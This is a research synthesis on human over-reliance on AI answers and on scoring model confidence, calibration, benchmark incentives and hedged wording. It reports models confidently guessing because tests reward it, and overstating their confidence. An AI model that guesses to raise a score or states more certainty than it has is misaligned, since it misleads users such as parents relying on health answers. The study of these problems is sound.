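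Accounts of the work report that people followed the wrong answers either 80% or 73% of the time. Both figures are correct, and both count only problems on which participants consulted the assistant. The higher figure is from the first experiment (79.8%), and the lower is from all three experiments together (73.2%). Participants in the first experiment consulted the assistant on only 52.8% of the problems for which it was set to be wrong, so they followed it on about 42% of all such problems.

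Even 42% overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without AI got 54% of the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy measures the harm better. For every 100 problems on which the assistant was set to be wrong, people gave about 14 more wrong answers than they would have given alone.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without AI, but people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). In the third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the assistant, compared with 20.0%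 in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Problems solved | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

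However, money and feedback did not reduce the harm from a wrong assistant. They raised accuracy when the assistant was wrong from 30.7% to 45.5%, but they raised accuracy without AI even more. Compared with working alone, using a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points without money and feedback and by 19 points with them. The difference between the two losses could be due to chance, since each participant in the third experiment solved only one problem without AI. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of money and feedback, because the same group got both.

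Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking. Their data cannot fully separate the two, because they counted every followed wrong answer as surrender, even if the participant had studied the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The experiments establish that people adopted wrong answers, but how much thought they gave those answers is an inference.

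People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of information search, found a similar effect of trust. Greater trust in the chatbot was associated with higher accuracy when its first answer was right and lower accuracy when it was wrong.

People follow errors that an AI makes on its own, as well as errors that researchers plant. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered incorrectly. People who saw its incorrect answers adopted them more than half the time.

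### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people ended up right or wrong, but someone who doesn't know can also decline to answer. Psychologists call this judgment suspension, and it protects people from acting on guesses. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI discourages judgment suspension.

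Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, said the animal was a boar, a crocodile or a wolf in different responses. The researchers accepted a sea monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird as correct. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they did not know.

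In Study 1a, people who could ask the live model each question declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed stored answers instead. There, people declined to answer 3% of the questions with AI and 44% without it.

The other three studies added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 2 also asked for confidence after every question. Study 3 dropped that request, which may have encouraged guessing, and reminded participants of the payment rule each time. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

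| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI led people to replace correct answers with wrong ones, as well as to answer questions they would otherwise have left at "I don't know". In the no-money condition of Study 2, people with AI gave about 34 more wrong answers per 100 questions than people without it. About 16 of these replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced correct answers. Average confidence was 76 with AI and 30 without it. A small part of that gap could come from people without AI who declined to answer and reported zero confidence. Even if everyone who declined had reported zero, average confidence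 among those who answered without AI would have been only about 36.

People were more careful with the AI when money was at stake. In Study 3, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right, but they still followed its advice at their own expense. Under the payment rule, the average participant in Study 2 would have lost about 7 cents over six questions without AI and 38 cents with it.

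Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that money would increase judgment suspension, but less so when AI was available, because a fluent answer would weaken the incentive to hold back. None of the three studies supported this. In Study 3, money raised suspension by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference well within chance. The result depends somewhat on the scale, since a rise from 2% to 8% is only 6 points but a fourfold increase. Even with money, most of the AI's effect remained.

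Unrequested advice had about the same effect as requested advice. This matters because search engines now place AI summaries above their results, so people see them without choosing to consult an AI. The accuracy in Study 4 suggests that people mostly copied the answers they saw. At least one of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle, was correct by the researchers' own key, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6%. Participants without money at stake scored 7%.

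All five studies used the same six questions, and getting one wrong had no consequences outside the experiment. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, but widespread searching seems unlikely because financial incentives did not improve accuracy among people without AI in Studies 3 and 4.

### Is it irrational to follow?

Deferring to an AI is sensible if people have reason to believe it is usually right. Participants were used to chatbots that answer most questions correctly, and the researchers had made these assistants unreliable without telling them. Someone who thought the AI was right 80% of the time would have expected to gain 6 cents per question by copying it and nothing by declining. That person could also rationally give up a correct answer they were only 60% sure of. Marcoccia and colleagues reply that people's deference cannot have been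 sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because their AI was nearly always wrong. But this judges the choice by the AI's actual accuracy rather than by what participants had reason to believe at the time.

Shaw and Nave accept much of this, and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their own data support the point more strongly than they say. If the assistant in the first experiment was right on half of the problems, people with AI solved about 51% overall, compared with 46% for people without it. They came out ahead with an assistant as reliable as a coin toss. If people's behavior stayed the same, an assistant would have to be right less than 36% of the time to do net harm, since

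0.36 × 71.0% + 0.64 × 31.5% ≈ 45.8%.

An assistant that was right 95% of the time would raise accuracy to 69%. But the advantage depends on how well people do alone. In the third experiment, where people received money and feedback, they solved 64.2% of problems without AI and 63.3% with it. Research on older decision aids puts the threshold for a helpful aid much higher. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may leave people worse off than no aid.

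*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task with the same information. This is fairer than judging them by whether they followed a wrong answer, because copying an error that nobody could have recognized does not count as a mistake. The paper attributes part of any shortfall from the ideal to following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

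The objection that copying was reasonable for people who trusted the AI does not explain all the results. If participants had copied only because they thought the AI was reliable, paying them for accuracy should not have made them consult it less. It did, which suggests that some of the copying was for convenience. The rise in confidence is harder to assess, because it would also be reasonable for someone who believed the AI was usually right.

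*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience to distrust an unreliable assistant. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn to distrust the unreliable AI.

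People usually get no feedback on subtle errors. A parent who gives a baby honey at six months will probably see no ill effects, and may conclude that the advice was sound. The parent can then be reasonable to trust the chatbot at every step and still end up with a false belief. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call the user foolish, but it does not make the harm any smaller.

### Do people check less as AI improves?

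If it is rational to rely on good sources, people should check a chatbot less as it improves, and they will then be less likely to catch its remaining errors. Engineers studied this problem in aircraft and control rooms long before chatbots existed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, which leads to failures. Complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable, and both experts and novices are prone to it. In one experiment the paper cites, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

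Checking less can be a reasonable choice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people seek information according to its expected value and what they must give up to get it. Suppose that a reader loses 50 units by acting on an error, and that checking an answer takes effort worth 1 unit and catches 60% of errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 50 = 1.5 units per answer, so the reader should check, and 20 errors per 1,000 answers get through. If the developer reduces the error rate to 3%, checking saves only 0.9 units, so the reader should stop, and all 30 errors per 1,000 answers get through. The reader is better off, because the average loss per answer, including the effort of checking, falls from 2 units to 1.5. But the more accurate chatbot has spread more false beliefs,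 and the reader's calculation leaves out the harm to people who hear them second-hand.

A more accurate assistant can lead people to follow more wrong answers only if they were catching many errors before. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the assistant already followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Even if they had stopped checking and followed all of them, an improvement that removed more than a fifth of the errors would have left them following fewer wrong answers than before. The danger is greater for professionals who review AI output carefully, because they catch more errors and would miss more if they stopped checking.

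Even people who are willing to check an AI's answers may overlook rare errors, just as people searching luggage overlook rare weapons. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them. Part of the reason seems to be drifting attention, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) linked to the misses in a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

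People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. A company could try the same with AI output by regularly adding known errors to the drafts its staff review.

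People can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare and still miss fewer in total. Per 1,000 images, Wolfe's participants would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare. If checking AI answers works the same way, better systems will still mislead people less often overall, but the improvement will be smaller than their error rates suggest. Heavier use could still increase the total number of harmful errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency then makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals as before.

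Better AI has made people's work worse in at least one field experiment. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each, and gave some of them algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. The abstract published by the Innovation Growth Lab reports that recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who put more effort and time into the resumes. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, developed a mathematical model of when this can happen, in which a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project. In the model, a better AI always improves the joint result if the worker judges its ability correctly, but if the worker overestimates it, effort can fall so much that the joint result gets worse.

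Evidence from chatbot answers is much more limited. In a US survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, many of the 1,503 respondents said they check AI output. People may overstate how much they check, and the survey cannot show whether they check less as answers improve. Jones and colleagues come closer to testing this. In their first experiment, which gave feedback, an AI that had been right four times in a row remained persuasive when it then argued for a false answer. However, only 24 people were in that situation, and four correct answers are a short record compared with months of daily use.

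*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

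None of these experiments directly tested the effect of error rate by placing the same subtle errors among chatbot answers at several realistic rates. Such a test takes a lot of reading, because at an error rate of 2% a participant would have to read 500 answers to see 10 errors. Researchers could instead recruit many people and show each person one error, after 10 correct answers for some and after 200 for others.

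## Scoring whether a model knows when it is wrong

If a chatbot reliably estimated how likely each of its answers was to be right, readers who cannot check every answer could check only the doubtful ones. Researchers can test these estimates without recruiting readers. They give a model hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, record its confidence in each answer it gives, and see whether its confidence was lower for the wrong ones.

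### Where the number comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies often withhold. The result is also the probability of one wording, while the reader wants the probability of the fact, which can be worded in several ways. For example, if a question asks for an age and the model gives "12 months" a probability of 50%, "one year" 30% and "six months" 20%, the correct age of one year has a total probability of 80%.

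It is simpler to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, but the reply is generated text, like the answer, and may not match the probabilities the model assigned to that answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tried this with five models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its o1. They generated yes/no reasoning problems automatically, so that the problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. All five models overestimated their chance of being right, by between 20% (o1) and 60% (GPT-3.5). Their stated confidence was similar, although their accuracy differed widely. People who answered some of the same problems got 66% right and estimated their accuracy at 70%. The models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products, but they show why researchers should not assume that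 stated confidence is accurate.

Researchers can also ask the same question several times and count the contradictions. If a model answers "12 months" seven times out of ten and "six months" the other three times, its confidence in "12 months" is 70%. With *k* repetitions,

confidence = 1 − (number of repetitions that contradict the answer) / *k*.

"One year" does not contradict "12 months", so differences in wording no longer matter. However, the method needs a judge, usually another model, to decide which answers contradict each other, and ten repetitions take about ten times as much compute as one.

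### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how good a model's confidence scores are. Calibration means, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

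ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *N*) × |share right in group *g* − average confidence in group *g*|,

where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of answers in the group and *N* the total number of answers.

Discrimination has its own measure, the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

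AUC = P(*p*<sub>right</sub> > *p*<sub>wrong</sub>) + ½ P(*p*<sub>right</sub> = *p*<sub>wrong</sub>).

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC corresponds to the test of human sensitivity in which a reader identifies which of two answers is wrong.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

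Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)².

Lower is better. Three imaginary models that each answer ten questions, and get six right, show how the measures differ:

| | Confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 95% on the six right answers, 90% on the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

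For Model B, the six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but Model A's confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt. Someone with time to check five of Model A's answers has to choose at random and will find two of the four errors on average. With Model B, they would check the five answers at 40% and find three errors. Model C's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but only a reader who sees all ten numbers together can use it to tell them apart. A parent who asks one question and gets a wrong age with "90%" beside it will believe it.

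ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. Putting Model C's 90% and 95% in one group would lower its ECE from 0.39 to 0.33. A low ECE can also hide large errors that cancel out. Model A's 60% confidence would match its average accuracy even if it were right 90% of the time on common facts and 30% on rare ones, as long as it answered equal numbers of each. The Brier score is worse when a model reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, if its accuracy varies between them. On questions that a model gets right 80% of the time, a confidence of 80% gives an average score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.20 for a confidence of 60%. Reporting the true probability always gives the best average score. But a poor Brier score does not show whether the problem is calibration or discrimination, so researchers report the measures together.

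AUC can also be used to compare very different signals, including the hedges that models add to their answers unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Most answers of both kinds had no hedge, so the AUC was only 0.56.

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

A chatbot that declined to answer whenever its confidence was low would make fewer errors, but it would also withhold some correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that current models would withhold many, because they are too poor at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. They think most progress in factual accuracy has come from models storing more facts, and little from models getting better at separating what they know from what they don't.

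As part of their evidence, they reviewed published AUC values for factual questions and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and averaged 0.79 over 30 model-task combinations. Savage and colleagues got no higher than 0.79 with GPT-4 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues got 0.68 to 0.72 with GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

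Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers are lost when errors are cut. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew a confidence for each from one of two overlapping distributions, the higher for right answers and the lower for wrong ones. They chose the distributions to resemble published results from real models, then adjusted the confidences to be nearly perfectly calibrated. The AUC was 0.71, and cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUC reached 0.95.

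The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the simulated model initially gets 750 right and 250 wrong. After withholding the doubtful answers, it gives about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers readers see are still wrong. Under the same two distributions, reducing that share to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers, instead of about half. The 97% figure depends heavily on the few answers with the highest confidence, where a simulation is least trustworthy, but it shows how much the choice of target matters.

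The loss also depends on the starting error rate. If 10% of answers were wrong at the outset and the distributions stayed the same, cutting wrong answers to 5% of all questions would mean losing about 20% of the right answers. The 52% figure therefore describes a model working near the limit of its knowledge, which is the case Yona and colleagues had in mind, since they were concerned with rare facts. It is a poor guide to how many right answers a chatbot would lose on everyday questions.

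Better methods might raise the AUC. Some researchers believe that models internally represent whether a statement is true, and that current techniques extract this information badly. Yona and colleagues consider the idea worth pursuing but doubt that such a representation covers all obscure facts, because methods that detect errors on one set of questions often fail on another. The AUC values they collected come mostly from models that companies have since replaced, and the argument doesn't rule out higher values for newer ones.

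When a model withholds an answer, the user may still be able to get it. A chatbot with a search engine can look up whatever it is unsure of, and Yona and colleagues want the model's confidence to determine when it searches. Without search, the loss depends on what other sources the user can consult. Yona and colleagues prefer faithful uncertainty, in which the model gives the doubtful answer with a hedge that matches its confidence. The user then still gets the answers that are right, and is warned that they may be wrong.

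### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. The second ranks higher, with 640 points to 600, even though it gave 360 wrong answers and the first gave none.

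Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a main reason models keep producing confident errors is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". This was true of nine of the ten widely used tests they examined. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below an answer with invented content. They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that are always in "test-taking" mode, guessing when they are unsure.

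The errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns of its training text. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because calibration requires it to spread probability over plausible dates it cannot tell apart. A finished product need not make these errors, since later training could teach the model to decline to answer.

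Penalties for wrong answers change the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is more than 0 only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1, answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With *k* = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with *k* = 9 it is 90%. When *k* = 1, the guessing model's score in the example above drops to 640 − 360 = 280 points, while the score of the model that declines stays at 600.

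Kalai and colleagues would state the confidence threshold in the instructions for every question. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t* / (1 − *t*) for a threshold *t*, which is the same rule rearranged. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold makes the test fairer to the models, and researchers can repeat the same questions at several thresholds to see whether a model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues want these rules added to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for confident errors would have little influence alongside dozens that reward guessing.

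The argument about incentives is convincing, but it does not establish how many of the confident errors in commercial chatbots come from test scores, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both rules and compare the results. Raters who prefer assured answers may also encourage these errors. If so, new scoring rules would remove only part of the problem.

### Results from AA-Omniscience

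Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has built a test that penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model works from memory, without a search engine, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each answer. When the model has to give the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, for instance, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it isn't certain counts as not attempted.

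The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is the rule above with *k* = 1. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%) but scored lower because it guessed so often.

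Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on the new version. Even so, in early December Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions right and a score of 67. The difference implies it got about 12% of the questions wrong.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

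hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers from the denominator, so it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. This does not mean that more than half of their answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 did not get the right answer on 21% of questions and gave a wrong answer on 12% of all questions, which implies a rate of roughly 57%.

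At the other end, two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had rates of 4%. Next came LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with 8%. A small model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything, as a comparison with a hypothetical one shows. The figures for the leading model are based on Claude Fable 5.2's, on the simplifying assumption that none of its answers were partially correct:

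| Out of 1,000 questions | Leading model | Hypothetical small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 120 | 76 |
| Declined | 90 | 874 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 13% | 60% |

The last row is usually more useful to readers. The hallucination rate makes the small model look about seven times as reliable, even though most of the answers it gives are wrong.

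The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If the leading model learned the answers to 50 of the questions it used to decline, it would still give 120 wrong answers, but out of 160 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 210, so its rate would rise from 57% to 75%. This affects the company's overall ranking of models because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the ranking score and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, for another 5%. Learning the 50 answers would therefore lower the test's contribution to the model's ranking score from about 10.0 points to 9.7. The test's main score, correct minus incorrect, doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 67 to 72.

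The high rates at the top of the accuracy table fit Kalai and colleagues' argument, since the most accurate models still guess on more than half of the remaining questions. The Gemini results suggest that guessing is partly a choice by developers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon at high effort also had the best AA-Omniscience result in the ranking in October. That counts somewhat against the view that a model must give up much knowledge to avoid errors, although the 4% comes from a different effort setting.

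To settle the point, researchers would need to know how many questions the Gemini models declined but would have answered correctly. AA-Omniscience can't provide this number because it doesn't record what a model would have answered if it had not declined. Researchers could get it by asking every question twice, once with permission to decline and once without.

These questions are also meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. People mostly ask easier questions, often with web search on, so neither the 12% nor the 59% is an estimate of how often users receive wrong answers.

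### Harm that the scores leave out

All of these scores treat errors as equally serious. A wrong date for a battle is penalized as heavily as a wrong age for when a child can safely eat honey, although a parent might reasonably want 99% confidence about the honey and accept a guess about the battle. The penalty *k* could in principle vary with the stakes. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users.

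Using these scores also assumes that seeing a model's confidence helps people. Sun and colleagues tested this by having people answer questions, then showing them a model's answer and letting them revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, whether or not its confidence was shown. But their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw the answer alone and by 7.6 points when they also saw the confidence. The models were overconfident, and confidence numbers from well-calibrated ones might have done better. People and models were also unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to which errors a reader would catch unaided.

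Most of the tests use questions with one short answer, but chatbots often write several paragraphs. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. A reader cannot tell from one confidence number for the whole answer which claim to check. Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, and note that counting the falsehoods would be natural. Scoring each claim separately would help, but not with omitted caveats, because the model states no confidence for them.

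A model's confidence is least useful for catching errors the model makes consistently. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same problems again, fewer than 2% of its answers changed in each round, though about a third were wrong. If confidence were measured by agreement across repetitions, nearly all of those wrong answers would have scored close to 100%. A chatbot that withholds low-confidence answers will therefore still give wrong answers like these. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to remove them.

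## Testing whether wording conveys uncertainty

An accurate confidence score doesn't help readers who can't see it, and chatbots usually show only words. Readers therefore have to judge how far to trust each claim from phrases like "probably" or "I think". These hedges help only if they are attached to the doubtful claims and readers respond to them. Researchers can check which claims are hedged from the text alone, but they need to test readers to find out whether hedges change what people believe and do.

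### Four ways to hedge badly

Suppose the parent whose baby swallowed some honey asks how soon symptoms would appear. The chatbot replies that the spores come from soil and that symptoms appear within three days. If the parent repeated the question, the chatbot would give the same answer about soil every time, but usually a different time for the symptoms. Infant botulism can take weeks to develop, so a parent who believed the three days would stop watching too early. The wording can hide the doubt in four ways:

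| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No hedge where one is due | "The spores come from soil. Symptoms appear within three days." |
| A hedge on everything | "The spores may come from soil. Symptoms might appear within three days." |
| A hedge on a minor point only | "The spores may come from soil. Symptoms appear within three days." |
| A general disclaimer | "The spores come from soil. Symptoms appear within three days. AI can make mistakes." |

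A good answer would state the origin of the spores plainly and add "I'm not sure" to the three days. (False balance is also a kind of misplaced hedge, but it needs tests of its own.)

### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so between 37% and 50% of the answers in each set were wrong.

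For 122 of the participants, the researchers left the explanations as the models wrote them. They then calculated the AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, for the models' token probabilities and for the participants' estimates:

| | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
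| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Since 0.5 is chance, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

The other 179 participants saw altered explanations. Each opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either long, short or just that sentence. The opening strongly affected readers' confidence. People also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence.

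The prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as the tone. When asked to sound unsure about a physics answer, GPT-3.5 suggested that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. A reader could doubt that answer because of the bad physics rather than the uncertain wording. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a cleaner design, which changes only marker words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", independently of any errors in the reasoning.

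Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as those for low-confidence answers that began "I am not sure". In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether people would learn to rely on the hedges or stop noticing them.

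Participants who saw exam questions also chose their own answers after reading the model's. Matched wording did not make these answers more accurate. Overall, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%.

A reader can know that an answer is doubtful without having a better one. Suppose a hedge lowers a reader's confidence in option A from 80% to 40%. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each if the reader knows nothing about the subject, so the reader should still choose A. The hedge has conveyed the uncertainty, but accuracy has not changed. The parent who doubts the three days, by contrast, can call a doctor or keep watching the baby. Hedges therefore reduce harm mainly when readers can do something other than guess, and an experiment that forces everyone to pick an answer will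 miss much of their benefit.

### Comparing the words with the model's confidence

Researchers can score faithful uncertainty, or how well hedges match the model's confidence, without any readers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare two numbers for each claim. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim if they had only the wording to go on. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. A second model acts as judge for both numbers. For an answer with *n* claims,

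faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

In the honey example, suppose the model's confidence is 1.0 for the soil and 0.3 for the three days. If a plain statement has a decisiveness of 1.0 and a "may" or "might" lowers it to 0.4, the scores are:

| Answer | Gap for soil | Gap for three days | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 0 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Hedge on everything | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
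| Hedge on the soil only | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
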